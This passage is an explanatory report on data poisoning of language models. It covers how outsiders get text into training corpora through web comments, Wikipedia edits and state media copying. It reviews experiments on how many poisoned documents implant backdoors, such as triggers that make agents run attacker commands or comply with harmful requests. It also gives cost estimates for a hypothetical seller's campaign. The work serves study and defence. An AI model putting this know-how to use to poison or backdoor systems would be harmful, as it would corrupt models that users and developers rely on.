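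At a 6.5% success rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles would have to make about 3,800 edits, all close to the time of the snapshot. Wikipedia would probably ban the attacker long before then, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. But an attacker targeting one article could try again each time a volunteer reverted the edit. Frontrunning therefore seems better suited to changing a few chosen facts than to bulk poisoning.

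The figure also describes a process that has since changed. In 2022, Wikimedia copied the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. It now publishes its files monthly and has deprecated the old text dumps in favour of a new export. The success rate for the new files could be higher or lower than 6.5%.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, and most of the rest comes from ordinary websites. Graf and colleagues measured how easily an outsider's comments on such sites could get into the corpus. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the three factors of the inclusion probability separately.

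They began with 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and searched the code of each for signs of a comment section. They found one on 3.4% of the pages. To avoid spamming real sites, they then worked on the saved copies, replacing genuine comments with their own short questions and answers, 37.5 words long on average. The text extractor that Dolma 3 uses kept 71.9% of these comments. Finally, they ran the extracted pages through Dolma 3's filters, and 5.5% passed. Starting from a million crawled pages, the losses look like this:

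| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The inclusion probability is therefore

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

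or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, which is slightly more than its own factors multiply to.) The deduplication step made no difference.

Most of the losses have little to do with the comment's content. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference from 5.5% significant. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, but survival did not improve significantly. Since the filters score whole pages, a seller gains more from choosing pages that are likely to pass than from rewording the comment. For example, the English filter removes six in ten of the pages that reach it, and a seller can avoid most of that loss by commenting only on pages in English.

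Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3 and point out that comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia contains. That would require the attacker to comment on every page that has a comment section, or about 73 million pages in Common Crawl's July 2026 crawl of 2.14 billion.

A more modest attacker might want only 250 inclusions, the number of documents that Anthropic needed for its backdoor. If he tries random pages from the crawl, he needs about

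$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000$$

attempts. But on about 97% of those pages he finds nowhere to comment and moves on. If he starts from a list of pages that take comments, the first factor drops out, and he needs only

$$\frac{250}{0.719 \times 0.055} \approx 6{,}300$$

placements. Both numbers describe the same campaign. The first counts the pages he looks at, and the second counts the comments he posts.

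The distinction matters because opening a page costs much less than posting a comment on it. Suppose a program can open a page for a hundredth of a cent, while each comment costs five cents, including the seller's spending on writing, accounts and getting past any bot checks. Opening 190,000 pages would cost $19 and posting 6,300 comments would cost $315, for a total of $334. Multiplying five cents by all 190,000 pages would give $9,500, about 28 times the campaign's cost. These prices are invented, but comments will make up most of the cost at any realistic prices.

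The 3.4% is probably too high, because some comment sections aren't open to everyone. In another sample from the same crawl, Graf and colleagues found 372,883 pages with comments, of which only 84,429 (23%) had a form that required no account. If the seller can use only those, the inclusion probability falls to about 0.03%, and he must look through about 820,000 pages. He still needs to post only 6,300 comments if the open pages pass the filters as often as the others.

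The effect of spam protection is harder to estimate. Graf and colleagues tested automated commenting only on their own installations of WordPress, with its default settings, and all three methods they tried worked. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments, but real site owners often add a spam filter or approve comments by hand, and a saved copy of a page doesn't show whether they did. If such protection stops nine comments in ten, the seller has to submit 63,000 to get 6,300 onto pages. The true rate could be higher or lower, and without it the cost of this route is uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

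HalfLife also starts from pages that the crawler has already saved, so it leaves out the chance that the crawler returns after the comment appears. Common Crawl describes its successive crawls as partial samples of a changing web. A comment doesn't enter the corpus if the crawler never revisits the page or if Maya deletes the comment before the next visit. Closed developers' crawlers may also visit different pages at different intervals.

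Even if 250 comments get into the corpus, they may have less effect than the 250 documents in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic's researchers wrote each of those documents to influence the model, whereas the seller adds about 37 words to a review that Maya wrote. Graf and colleagues avoid this problem in their own training experiments by measuring the dose as a share of tokens.

### Why adverts fail

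A seller can buy advertising space on thousands of sites without dealing with their owners, but Graf and colleagues found that these adverts don't get into Common Crawl. In place of an advert, the site's own page contains an empty slot and a script. When a reader opens the page, the script starts an auction among advertisers, and the browser then loads the winning advert. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so it saves the empty slot. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages.

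Some crawlers run scripts and load adverts as a browser would. In a test on 10,000 pages, however, 76% of the ad slots held a frame, a separate document from another site that the browser keeps apart from the surrounding page. A crawler that extracts the page's text doesn't get the words inside the frame. Another 5.6% held text in the page itself, but none of it came from an advertiser. It was stray code and topic links that Google generates when no advert fills the slot.

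A stove company could therefore spend any amount on automated advertising without getting any ad text into the corpus. The result doesn't apply to sponsored articles, which publishers put on their pages as ordinary text. Graf and colleagues excluded them because the site's owner has to approve each one, which makes it hard to buy thousands.

### The same text in other pipelines

All of HalfLife's filter rates come from Dolma 3, and other developers filter differently. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the pipelines of three other open corpora (FineWeb, C4 and DCLM) and ran the same material through each. Some of it came from Poison Fountain, a service that saboteurs use to feed crawlers faulty text and code. They also tested raw pages from Common Crawl for comparison.

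| | C4 | FineWeb | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 15.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |

The same poison was about 500 times as likely to survive in C4 as in DCLM. With the rates for raw pages in place of HalfLife's 5.5%, the seller needs about 2,300 placements to get 250 comments into a corpus like C4, and about 170,000 for one like DCLM. These estimates are rough because pages with comments aren't typical and each pipeline extracts text differently. Still, the choice of pipeline affects the cost far more than any change the seller can make to his wording.

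DCLM removes nearly all raw pages too, so its low pass rate doesn't show that it can detect poison. FineWeb's pipeline removes much of Poison Fountain's text because it resembles technical documentation, and it removes an even larger share of real technical documentation, of which only 0.3% passes. Code passes more easily. Zhang and colleagues found that 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed the filters of StarCoder2, an open model for programming, compared with 95.0% of raw GitHub code. Two thirds of the poisoned code they checked by hand contained errors. However, StarCoder2's pipeline takes files from code repositories, so someone would first have to upload the code to one.

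### Outsiders' text in real corpora

Simulations can miss obstacles on the real web, so it helps to look for outsiders' text in actual crawls. Zhang and colleagues followed eight web addresses that Reddit users had identified as serving poison or crawler traps. Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from three of them between January and June 2026. It had stored no poison from the other five, which suggests that even people who own a whole site and want crawlers to take its text often fail. The reasons were mundane. One site blocked AI crawlers, for example, and another assembled its text in the browser, where Common Crawl couldn't see it.

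Getting from the archive into a corpus was harder still. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two 2025 crawls for the 36 pages those crawls had captured from a trap called Nepenthes, and found one. Their reproduction of FineWeb's pipeline had let through 3.0% of archived pages from the same trap. At that rate, 1.08 of the 36 pages would be expected to get through. One page is very little evidence, but it suggests that the reproduced pipelines behave much like the real ones.

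Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and its multilingual companion for pages from state media websites, including those of independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. In English, these pages made up 0.19% of the 2025 data. The share of these pages from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, assuming each outlet's 2025 classification applies to every year. Much of the latest part of that rise happened because independent publishers began blocking crawlers, which left the controlled outlets with a larger share of a shrinking total.

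The shares are much higher in languages with less text on the web. State media supplied 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. More than half of the state media pages in Uyghur and Belarusian came from controlled outlets. Carlini and colleagues calculated that one megabyte of text would make up about 0.001% of the English part of CC-100, a multilingual corpus drawn from Common Crawl, but 9.1% of the part in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia.

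Counting pages by website misses text that other sites have copied. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, another open corpus, with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found that 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, shared long runs of words with those articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from the Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

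Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Twelve percent of 1.64% is 0.2%, the same share of Chinese pages that Li and colleagues found by counting websites. The two studies used different corpora and different lists of outlets, so the agreement is partly luck, but copying by other sites could easily account for the gap between 0.2% and 1.64%. Copying also lets a publisher get text into a corpus through sites he never contacted and does not pay for.

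Governments write this material to influence people, so most of it isn't poison, and Waight and colleagues believe that its effect on models has so far been unintentional. It still shows how much text a well-funded publisher can get past the filters without trying. It has probably entered closed corpora as well. When Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first ten words of phrases distinctive of Chinese state media, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

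## Pretraining experiments on how much poison is needed

The stove seller's 250 comments are worth posting only if 250 is enough to influence a model. Researchers measure how much poison is needed by training models from scratch on data they have poisoned. Each run is expensive, so nearly all the evidence comes from models far smaller than commercial ones.

### From a share to a count

Until late 2025, researchers usually stated the amount of poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the data. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, including 100 million from the attacker. They then fine-tuned the models into chatbots on clean data and checked which attacks still worked.

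Three of the four attacks persisted through fine-tuning. A backdoor that made the model produce gibberish worked on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. Another made the model repeat text from its prompt that might be private. A belief-manipulation attack shifted the model's preferences between rival products and its answers to factual comparisons, such as whether Texas is larger than California. The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not persist. The gibberish backdoor also persisted when only 0.001% of the pretraining data, or one million tokens, was poisoned.

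Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, so their results can't show whether the share of poison or the absolute amount mattered. If attackers need to poison a fixed share of the training data, larger models are harder to poison, because developers train them on more data. Under a common rule of thumb, Chinchilla-optimal training, a model with 13 billion parameters is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and poisoning 0.1% of that data would take 260 million tokens. For a corpus of ten trillion tokens, the same share would be ten billion.

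Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Their experiment, run by Anthropic and two British institutes, produced the figure of 250 documents. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, and trained the two smaller sizes again on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each of these eight corpora at random positions and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

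Souly and colleagues used the gibberish backdoor because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model first. They had each model continue 300 passages of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 20, each token is on average as hard to guess as a choice among 20 equally likely options. Gibberish has a very high perplexity, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

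With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, it failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is a tiny share of the larger corpora:

| Model size | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
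| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no extra protection. In every run, the backdoor appeared after the model had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents. UK AISI's statement *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* concludes that poisoning may be more feasible than people had believed.

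Souly and colleagues tried only three doses, so the true threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 250 documents. Their documents were long, at about 1,680 tokens each. A 37-word comment is about 50 tokens, so the seller would need about 8,400 comments to supply as much text as 250 of these documents.

### A second backdoor, and clean training afterwards

To test whether the result held for other behaviours, Souly and colleagues tried to make a model switch from English to German after a trigger. They used Pythia, an open model of 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published saved copies from throughout its training. These copies let the researchers resume training partway through, with poison added, at much lower cost than starting again.

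The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. It also made no difference whether the poison was added a quarter of the way through training, halfway through or near the end. But the attack probably needed more than 250 examples. A model trains on examples in batches and adjusts its weights after each batch. In the runs that used entirely poisoned batches, the attack needed about four batches of 1,024, or roughly 4,100 examples. Packing the poison together is inefficient, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate adjustments, so fewer examples might be enough if they were spread across more batches.

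Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor slowly. In one run, each doubling of the amount of clean training lowered the backdoor's success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The speed of the decline depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, for reasons they couldn't explain.

Fine-tuning worked much faster. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, the backdoor almost disappeared. But those examples targeted the exact behaviour they had implanted, and a developer who didn't know that the backdoor involved German would have no reason to choose them. Souly and colleagues did not test realistic fine-tuning, and nobody has shown that a gibberish backdoor from 250 documents would survive it in a model of 13 billion parameters. The evidence that such backdoors do survive comes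 from Zhang and colleagues' smaller models, which were trained on at least a million poisoned tokens.

### Backdoors that make a model act

A fraudster has little use for a model that outputs gibberish and would rather have one that acts for him. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor meant to make an agent run an attacker's command. Agents are models that can run commands on a user's computer. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned them on clean data in three stages, and counted a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries.

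| Poisoned documents | Runs | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | Five, at all three sizes | 0% |
| 2,500 | Four, at all three sizes | 0% to 1.4% |
| 50,000 | Three, one at each size | 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from smallest to largest |
| About 500,000 (0.1% of tokens) | 4-billion model, three runs for each trigger | 10.5% with a rare trigger, 92.7% with an ordinary one |

Allowing 32 tries makes the attack look more effective. On a single try, the success rate for the largest dose falls from 92.7% to 50.9%, and from 10.5% to 1.8%. On the other hand, the poisoned documents were only about 200 tokens each, so 2,500 of them are a fairer match than 250 for the amount of text in Souly and colleagues' experiment, though even 2,500 had almost no effect.

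The results for 50,000 poisoned documents don't fit well with the idea that only the number of poisoned documents matters. The success rate was 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which trained on 40 billion tokens, but 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model, which trained on 100 billion. The difference may be due to chance, because each figure comes from a single run and repeated runs differed a lot. With the rare trigger and a poisoning rate of 0.1%, three runs of the largest model gave success rates between 3.8% and 20.0%.

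Clean fine-tuning did not remove this backdoor. In the largest model, the ordinary trigger had a success rate of 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. Hu and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues as showing that backdoors survive fine-tuning, but the German backdoor in Souly and colleagues' paper did not.

Harder behaviours therefore seem to need more poisoned examples, even where the number of these examples matters more than their share of the training data. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern for a backdoor implanted by fine-tuning, which depended on the number of poisoned examples but never worked with fewer than 750.

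### Changing ordinary answers

The stove seller needs belief manipulation instead of a backdoor, because his customers will never type a trigger. The best evidence on how much poison that takes comes from Graf and colleagues, who ran training experiments after measuring web comments.

The researchers chose three pairs of rivals, such as Citroën and Renault, and for each pair wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one side. They mixed 40 from each set into the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, at 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of tokens. They used the other 20 to test whether the model gave an answer favouring Citroën, for example, a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without the poison preferred the attacker's side 52% to 55% of the time.

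Before fine-tuning, poison raised this by between 3 and 21 percentage points. Although Graf and colleagues report their doses as shares, the effect seems to depend mostly on the amount of poison. They used about 40 training tokens per parameter, so it is possible to convert each share into a number of tokens and compare models that received similar amounts:

| Poison tokens | Smaller model | Larger model |
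|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65 million parameters: +9.5 points | 709 million: +11.1 points |
| 520,000 to 600,000 | 150 million: +16.0 points | 1.3 billion: +11.2 points |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million: +18.6 points | 709 million: +17.6 points |
| 5 to 6 million | 150 million: +20.1 points | 1.3 billion: +18.7 points |

In each row, the larger model trained on about nine to eleven times as much data as the smaller one. If the poison's share of the data determined the effect, the larger model should have shifted much less, but in three of the four rows the two models differ by no more than two points. So the number of poisoned examples may matter for belief manipulation too, at least before fine-tuning. However, the test was easy because the held-out questions closely resembled the poison.

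Fine-tuning then removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At a dose of 0.1%, the shift in the smallest model fell from 18.6 points to 7.4, and in the largest from 19.0 to 2.6. More poison didn't consistently increase the shift that remained. In the largest model, it was 2.3 points at a dose of 0.001%, 3.3 at 0.01% and 2.6 at 0.1%. Each score was based on only 60 held-out questions, so differences this small could be noise.

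The format of the poison also mattered. The results so far come from text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Graf and colleagues also tested the same material without any labels, which is closer to what the seller would write under Maya's review. It worked just as well before fine-tuning, but afterwards the largest model's shift was −0.3 points, so a seller who got a million such comments into the corpus might gain nothing.

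Zhang and colleagues found a more persistent effect. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, their belief manipulation was still measurable after fine-tuning, including in a 7-billion-parameter model. They also wrote their poison as conversations, but used different data for fine-tuning. It is unclear which difference explains the disagreement, so the seller can't assume that a larger model will always lose the bias.

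The best-known dollar figure comes from a study of medical misinformation. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. Harmful output rose by 4.8%, but the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests. The false claims came from 2,000 articles that another language model wrote for $5. Poisoning the same share of the two trillion tokens used to train Llama 2, an open model from Meta, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100.

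These prices cover only the writing, and getting the articles into a corpus will usually cost far more. The estimate for Llama 2 assumes that the dose needed is a fixed share of the training data. If it is a fixed number of articles instead, 2,000 would be enough for Llama 2 as well, which would save only $95 on writing but much more on placements.

False claims may need a larger dose when the model also trains on the truth. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the training of existing models on a small corpus about 52 facts, in which between 10% and 100% of the statements were false. At 10%, the models gave the false answer only 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% they did so 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55% of the time. (The abstract gives the 55% figure for doses from 50% upwards, which doesn't match the results.)

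When every statement was false, answers began to shift after about 100,000 tokens. The models in the 10% condition had processed a similar amount of false text by the end of training, but few of their answers had changed. This suggests that the true statements weakened the effect of the false ones. Nobody trains a commercial model on a corpus like this, so the percentages don't apply to web-scale data. But the seller's claims probably face similar competition from honest reviews of stoves.

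### When the dose should grow with the data

Two theoretical papers from 2026 help to explain these results, although neither derives the constant count.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study general damage to a model, which is the saboteur's goal. They compare the perplexity of ordinary text under a poisoned model and under an identical clean one. In their training runs, the relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law

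$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

where *ε* is the poisoned share of the data. To cause a given amount of damage, the saboteur therefore needs a share of

$$\varepsilon = \left(\frac{\Delta}{C}\right)^{1/a}$$

If *C* and *a* stay the same, doubling the corpus doubles the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs. In practice, both change with the size of the model and the length of training, so the rule is only approximate.

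The exponent *a* determines how quickly the damage fades as the poison becomes rarer. In a simple, smooth model, *a* should be 2. A small share of poison *ε* moves the weights by a distance proportional to *ε*. Clean training has already brought the loss to its minimum, where its slope is zero, so the loss rises with the square of that distance. But the measured exponents were not whole numbers.

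To explain them, Halder and colleagues assume that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information, and that the learner caps the influence of any single example at *τ*. Lowering the cap reduces the harm poison can do but discards information from clean examples. They work out this tradeoff exactly for a model with many separate features, where each training example concerns only one feature. The probability that a clean example exceeds a size *t* is *t*<sup>−*q*</sup>, so a larger *q* means that extreme clean examples are rarer.

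If each feature has only a few examples, the damage is

$$\Delta \approx K\tau^{-q} + M\varepsilon\tau^2$$

where *K* and *M* are constants. The first term is the information lost to the cap and the second is the harm from poison. The sum is smallest when *τ* is proportional to *ε*<sup>−1/(*q*+2)</sup>, which gives

$$\Delta \propto \varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$$

If each feature has plenty of examples, with *A* and *B* as constants, the damage is instead

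$$\Delta \approx \left(A\tau^{-(q-1)} + B\varepsilon\tau\right)^2$$

and the best cap gives

$$\Delta \propto \varepsilon^{2-2/q}$$

With *q* = 2, the exponent is ½ when examples are scarce, so cutting the share of poison by a factor of 100 cuts the damage by a factor of 10. When examples are plentiful, the exponent is 1, and the same cut reduces the damage by a factor of 100. The exponents differ because a single poisoned example can outweigh the two or three clean ones that concern the same feature, but has little influence among thousands.

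The same reasoning suggests that an attacker's dose should stay constant as the corpus grows if the number of clean documents on the topic does, and should rise if that number rises. A nonsense trigger is the extreme case of a constant dose, because no clean document contains it. The dose should behave similarly for a data void, but grow with the corpus for a popular subject such as camping stoves. This goes beyond what Halder and colleagues claim, since they measured average damage and tested no targeted attack. It also fits poorly with Graf and colleagues' results on car brands, which many web pages discuss. Perhaps few of those pages say directly which brand is better, so the poison had few clean documents to outweigh.

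Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, deal with backdoors directly, in a classifier with a single artificial neuron. They ask how strong a trigger must be, written *α*, if a fraction *π* of one class of training examples is poisoned. In a model that can't learn new features, the poison tilts the weights by an amount proportional to *πα*. A trigger of strength *α* in the input then pushes the output by an amount that depends on *πα*². To keep the push constant as *π* shrinks, the attacker needs

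$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}$$

If the neuron can learn a feature that detects the trigger, the push depends on *πα*⁴ instead, and the requirement becomes

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}$$

If a corpus grows twentyfold while the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the trigger must become 4.5 times as strong to keep its effect on a model that doesn't learn features, but only 2.1 times as strong for one that does. Dilution is therefore a weaker defence for models that learn features.

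Seddik and Seddik describe this as consistent with the near-constant count that Souly and colleagues found, but the two results are only loosely consistent. For a trigger of fixed strength, both formulas still require a fixed share of poison, and it is hard to say how strong a nonsense word would be. The constant count remains an experimental finding, and no one has proved that it continues beyond the sizes researchers have tested.

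### Doses for commercial models

The amount of poison needed is best measured for the gibberish backdoor. The largest corpus in that experiment held 260 billion tokens. In the public summaries of their training content for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, OpenAI and Anthropic each report more than ten trillion tokens of text, at least 38 times as many. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant, 250 would still be enough. If it instead grows in proportion to the corpus above 13 billion parameters, the attacker would need 0.00016% of ten trillion tokens, or about 9,600 documents. A small group of volunteers with their own websites could still publish that many.

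But gibberish, the poison with the smallest known dose, fails against a developer who has another model rewrite all the training text. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the claims used for belief manipulation.

In every run, 2,500 poisoned documents were too few to make an agent execute a command, while 500,000 worked well with one kind of trigger. The results in between are too erratic to estimate how many documents a fraudster would need.

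Sellers and propagandists can roughly estimate the dose needed to influence a model that has not been fine-tuned, but not the dose for a finished assistant. In Graf and colleagues' model of 1.3 billion parameters, 520,000 tokens produced a shift of about 11 points before fine-tuning. That is about 10,000 comments in the corpus. At the pass rates measured for Dolma 3, a seller would have to place about 260,000 comments to get that many through, which would cost $13,000 at an invented price of five cents each. If the seller instead needs 0.001% of a ten-trillion-token corpus, he must place about 50 million comments, for $2.5 million. In either case, fine-tuning may remove the bias.

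The largest of these models has 13 billion parameters, and the largest in experiments that included fine-tuning has 7 billion. Hu and colleagues note that many developers now add a phase of training on high-quality data near the end of pretraining, and the effect of this phase on poison is unknown. The trends with model size also point in opposite directions. In Hu and colleagues' runs at a 0.1% dose, success with the ordinary trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. In Graf and colleagues' runs, larger models kept less of the bias after fine-tuning. Both trends come from models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, too small a range to predict what would happen in a commercial assistant.

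## Fine-tuning experiments and the price of access

Furukawa and Oprea (2026) point out in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning datasets often hold only thousands of examples. Each example therefore has much more influence than a web page does in pretraining, and less training follows that could erase its effect. But outsiders can contribute fine-tuning data only if the developer chooses them, whereas anyone can comment on Maya's camping page.

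The cost of getting *n* poisoned examples into a dataset is roughly

$$C = E + \frac{cn}{p}$$

where *E* is the cost of gaining access, *c* is the cost of each attempt and *p* is the chance that an attempt ends up in the data. For web comments, *E* is close to zero and *p* is small, so almost all the money goes on repeated attempts. A contractor whose work the developer normally accepts has a *p* close to one and may need fewer than 100 examples. If each takes 50 cents' worth of effort to write, 90 of them cost $45, and nearly everything depends on *E*.

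### Ways in

Developers pay contractors to write examples and annotators to judge rival answers. For instance, contractors wrote the problems in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics questions. Souly and colleagues warn that attackers could infiltrate this workforce, but they call the feasibility "less well studied" and give no price. The price might be negative, because the developer pays wages for the work that contains the poison. But the attacker spends time on applications and tests and risks dismissal. He also usually can't choose his tasks, so a stove seller assigned to correct chemistry answers would have little opportunity to praise the Tarnwick.

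Publishing a dataset on Hugging Face costs almost nothing, but the dataset has no effect until a developer uses it. The attacker's main expense is making it good enough to attract users. He could also contribute to a source that dataset builders already like. LIMA, a small fine-tuning dataset, includes questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, so a well-written forum answer could have got into it.

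The same hub hosts finished models, and anyone who uploads one controls all of its training. Furukawa and Oprea note that companies can reduce this risk by getting their base models from trusted sources. That precaution does not protect against poison in the examples a company then collects itself.

Some of those examples come from the public. Researchers fine-tuned Vicuna on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on a site called ShareGPT. Other projects host a chatbot and keep the conversations. Furukawa and Oprea distinguish direct submission, in which a contributor writes both the question and the answer, from hosted interaction, in which the contributor writes only the question and the chatbot answers. An account on a hosted chatbot is cheap or free, so the main unknown is *p*. If a developer trained on one conversation in 10,000, an attacker would need 900,000 conversations to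 get 90 examples in. The same uncertainty applies to feedback buttons, since a developer may discard most of the ratings it collects.

### Customers who poison their own copy

Some companies let customers fine-tune a private copy of a commercial model by uploading examples. *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) considers a customer who wants to remove a model's safety training through fine-tuning. The company screens uploads for harmful material, so he hides a few harmful examples in a large, otherwise harmless dataset.

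This resembles poisoning, but the customer needs only an account and the fine-tuning fee, and he knows that the company will train on whatever passes its screening. His main risks are a rejected upload and a closed account. The attack changes only his own copy of the model, so it affects nobody else unless he offers that copy to others. A stove seller who fine-tuned a private model to praise the Tarnwick would have changed only the answers he received himself.

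Researchers can't add examples to a developer's own data, so they often use these services to study outsiders' attacks. Their results help estimate how many poisoned examples an outsider needs, but provide no information about *E*.

### How many examples are enough

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Each poisoned example contained a harmful request, the trigger and a compliant answer. For each one, they added an example of a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The rest of the data was ordinary instructions. They varied the total from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, as in pretraining. In one run with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, the model complied with 96% of harmful requests that had the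 trigger and refused all those without it.

They then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older commercial model, to implant the backdoor that switches the model from English to German. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to push the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are less than 0.1% of the largest dataset.

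Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these runs. For *β* poisoned examples in a dataset of *n*, the success rate is about

$$\text{success} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{b^{\beta}}$$

with *b* close to 0.9. Solving for *β* gives

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\ln(1/b)}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(n/2)}{\ln(1/\text{success})}\right)$$

The dose therefore grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. For a success rate of 80%, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the dose by about 17%, whatever the value of *b*. The formula is less reliable for absolute doses: with *b* rounded to 0.9, it gives 32 and 37, well below the 50 to 90 in the actual runs. Souly and colleagues also caution that many other formulas would fit about as well.

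The developer's settings made a larger difference. The dose needed for an 80% success rate ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which controls how far each batch of examples moves the model's weights. An outsider normally can't know this setting. The order of the data mattered too. The backdoor in the Llama model worked best when the poison was spread evenly through fine-tuning, as happens when a developer shuffles its data. Poison placed at the start mostly failed because the clean examples that followed erased the backdoor.

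Later fine-tuning can protect a model here too. Training on about 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate of the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor to below 30%. As with Pythia, however, the researchers knew which behaviour to remove.

### Paying for better examples

Souly and colleagues drew their poisoned examples at random from a larger pool. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can do far better by choosing them carefully. In three backdoor experiments on LLaMA-3-8B, success ranged from 3% to 80% among sets with the same number of poisoned examples.

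Testing every set is impossible, because there are about 10<sup>21</sup> ways to choose nine examples from a pool of 900. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned the model on several hundred random sets and trained a small language model to predict from the text how well a set would work. They used its predictions to decide which other sets were worth a full test. In their small-scale experiments, they allowed 1,500 test runs for each backdoor:

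| Backdoor | Poisoned and clean examples | Average random set | Best of 1,500 random sets | Learned selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmless requests | 4 and 200 | 4% | 39% | 72% |
| Output a destructive command | 5 and 100 | 39% | 76% | 92% |
| Agree to harmful requests | 2 and 100 | 28% | 52% | 67% |

Effective poisoning sets contain examples that complement each other. As examples were added one at a time for the refusal backdoor, the success rate rose from 0% with two to 33% with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the single best example had no effect, so the number of poisoned examples is an incomplete measure of dose.

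Each small run took about three minutes on one high-end processor, so a search used about 76 hours of processor time, which Muhamed and colleagues price at $75 to $150. A full-scale run took 40 minutes, so 1,500 of them would cost $1,000 to $2,000 at the same rates. They avoided most of this expense by training the predictor on small runs and then testing only about ten sets at full scale. These sets reached success rates of 58% to 80%, compared with 20% to 34% for random sets.

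Whether selection is worth $100 depends on the price of a placement. If selection lets an attacker use five examples instead of 50, it pays for itself when each placement costs more than about $2.20. The stove seller, who can post comments for five cents each, should post more of them instead. A contractor who can slip in only a handful of examples before a supervisor notices has a much better reason to pay for selection.

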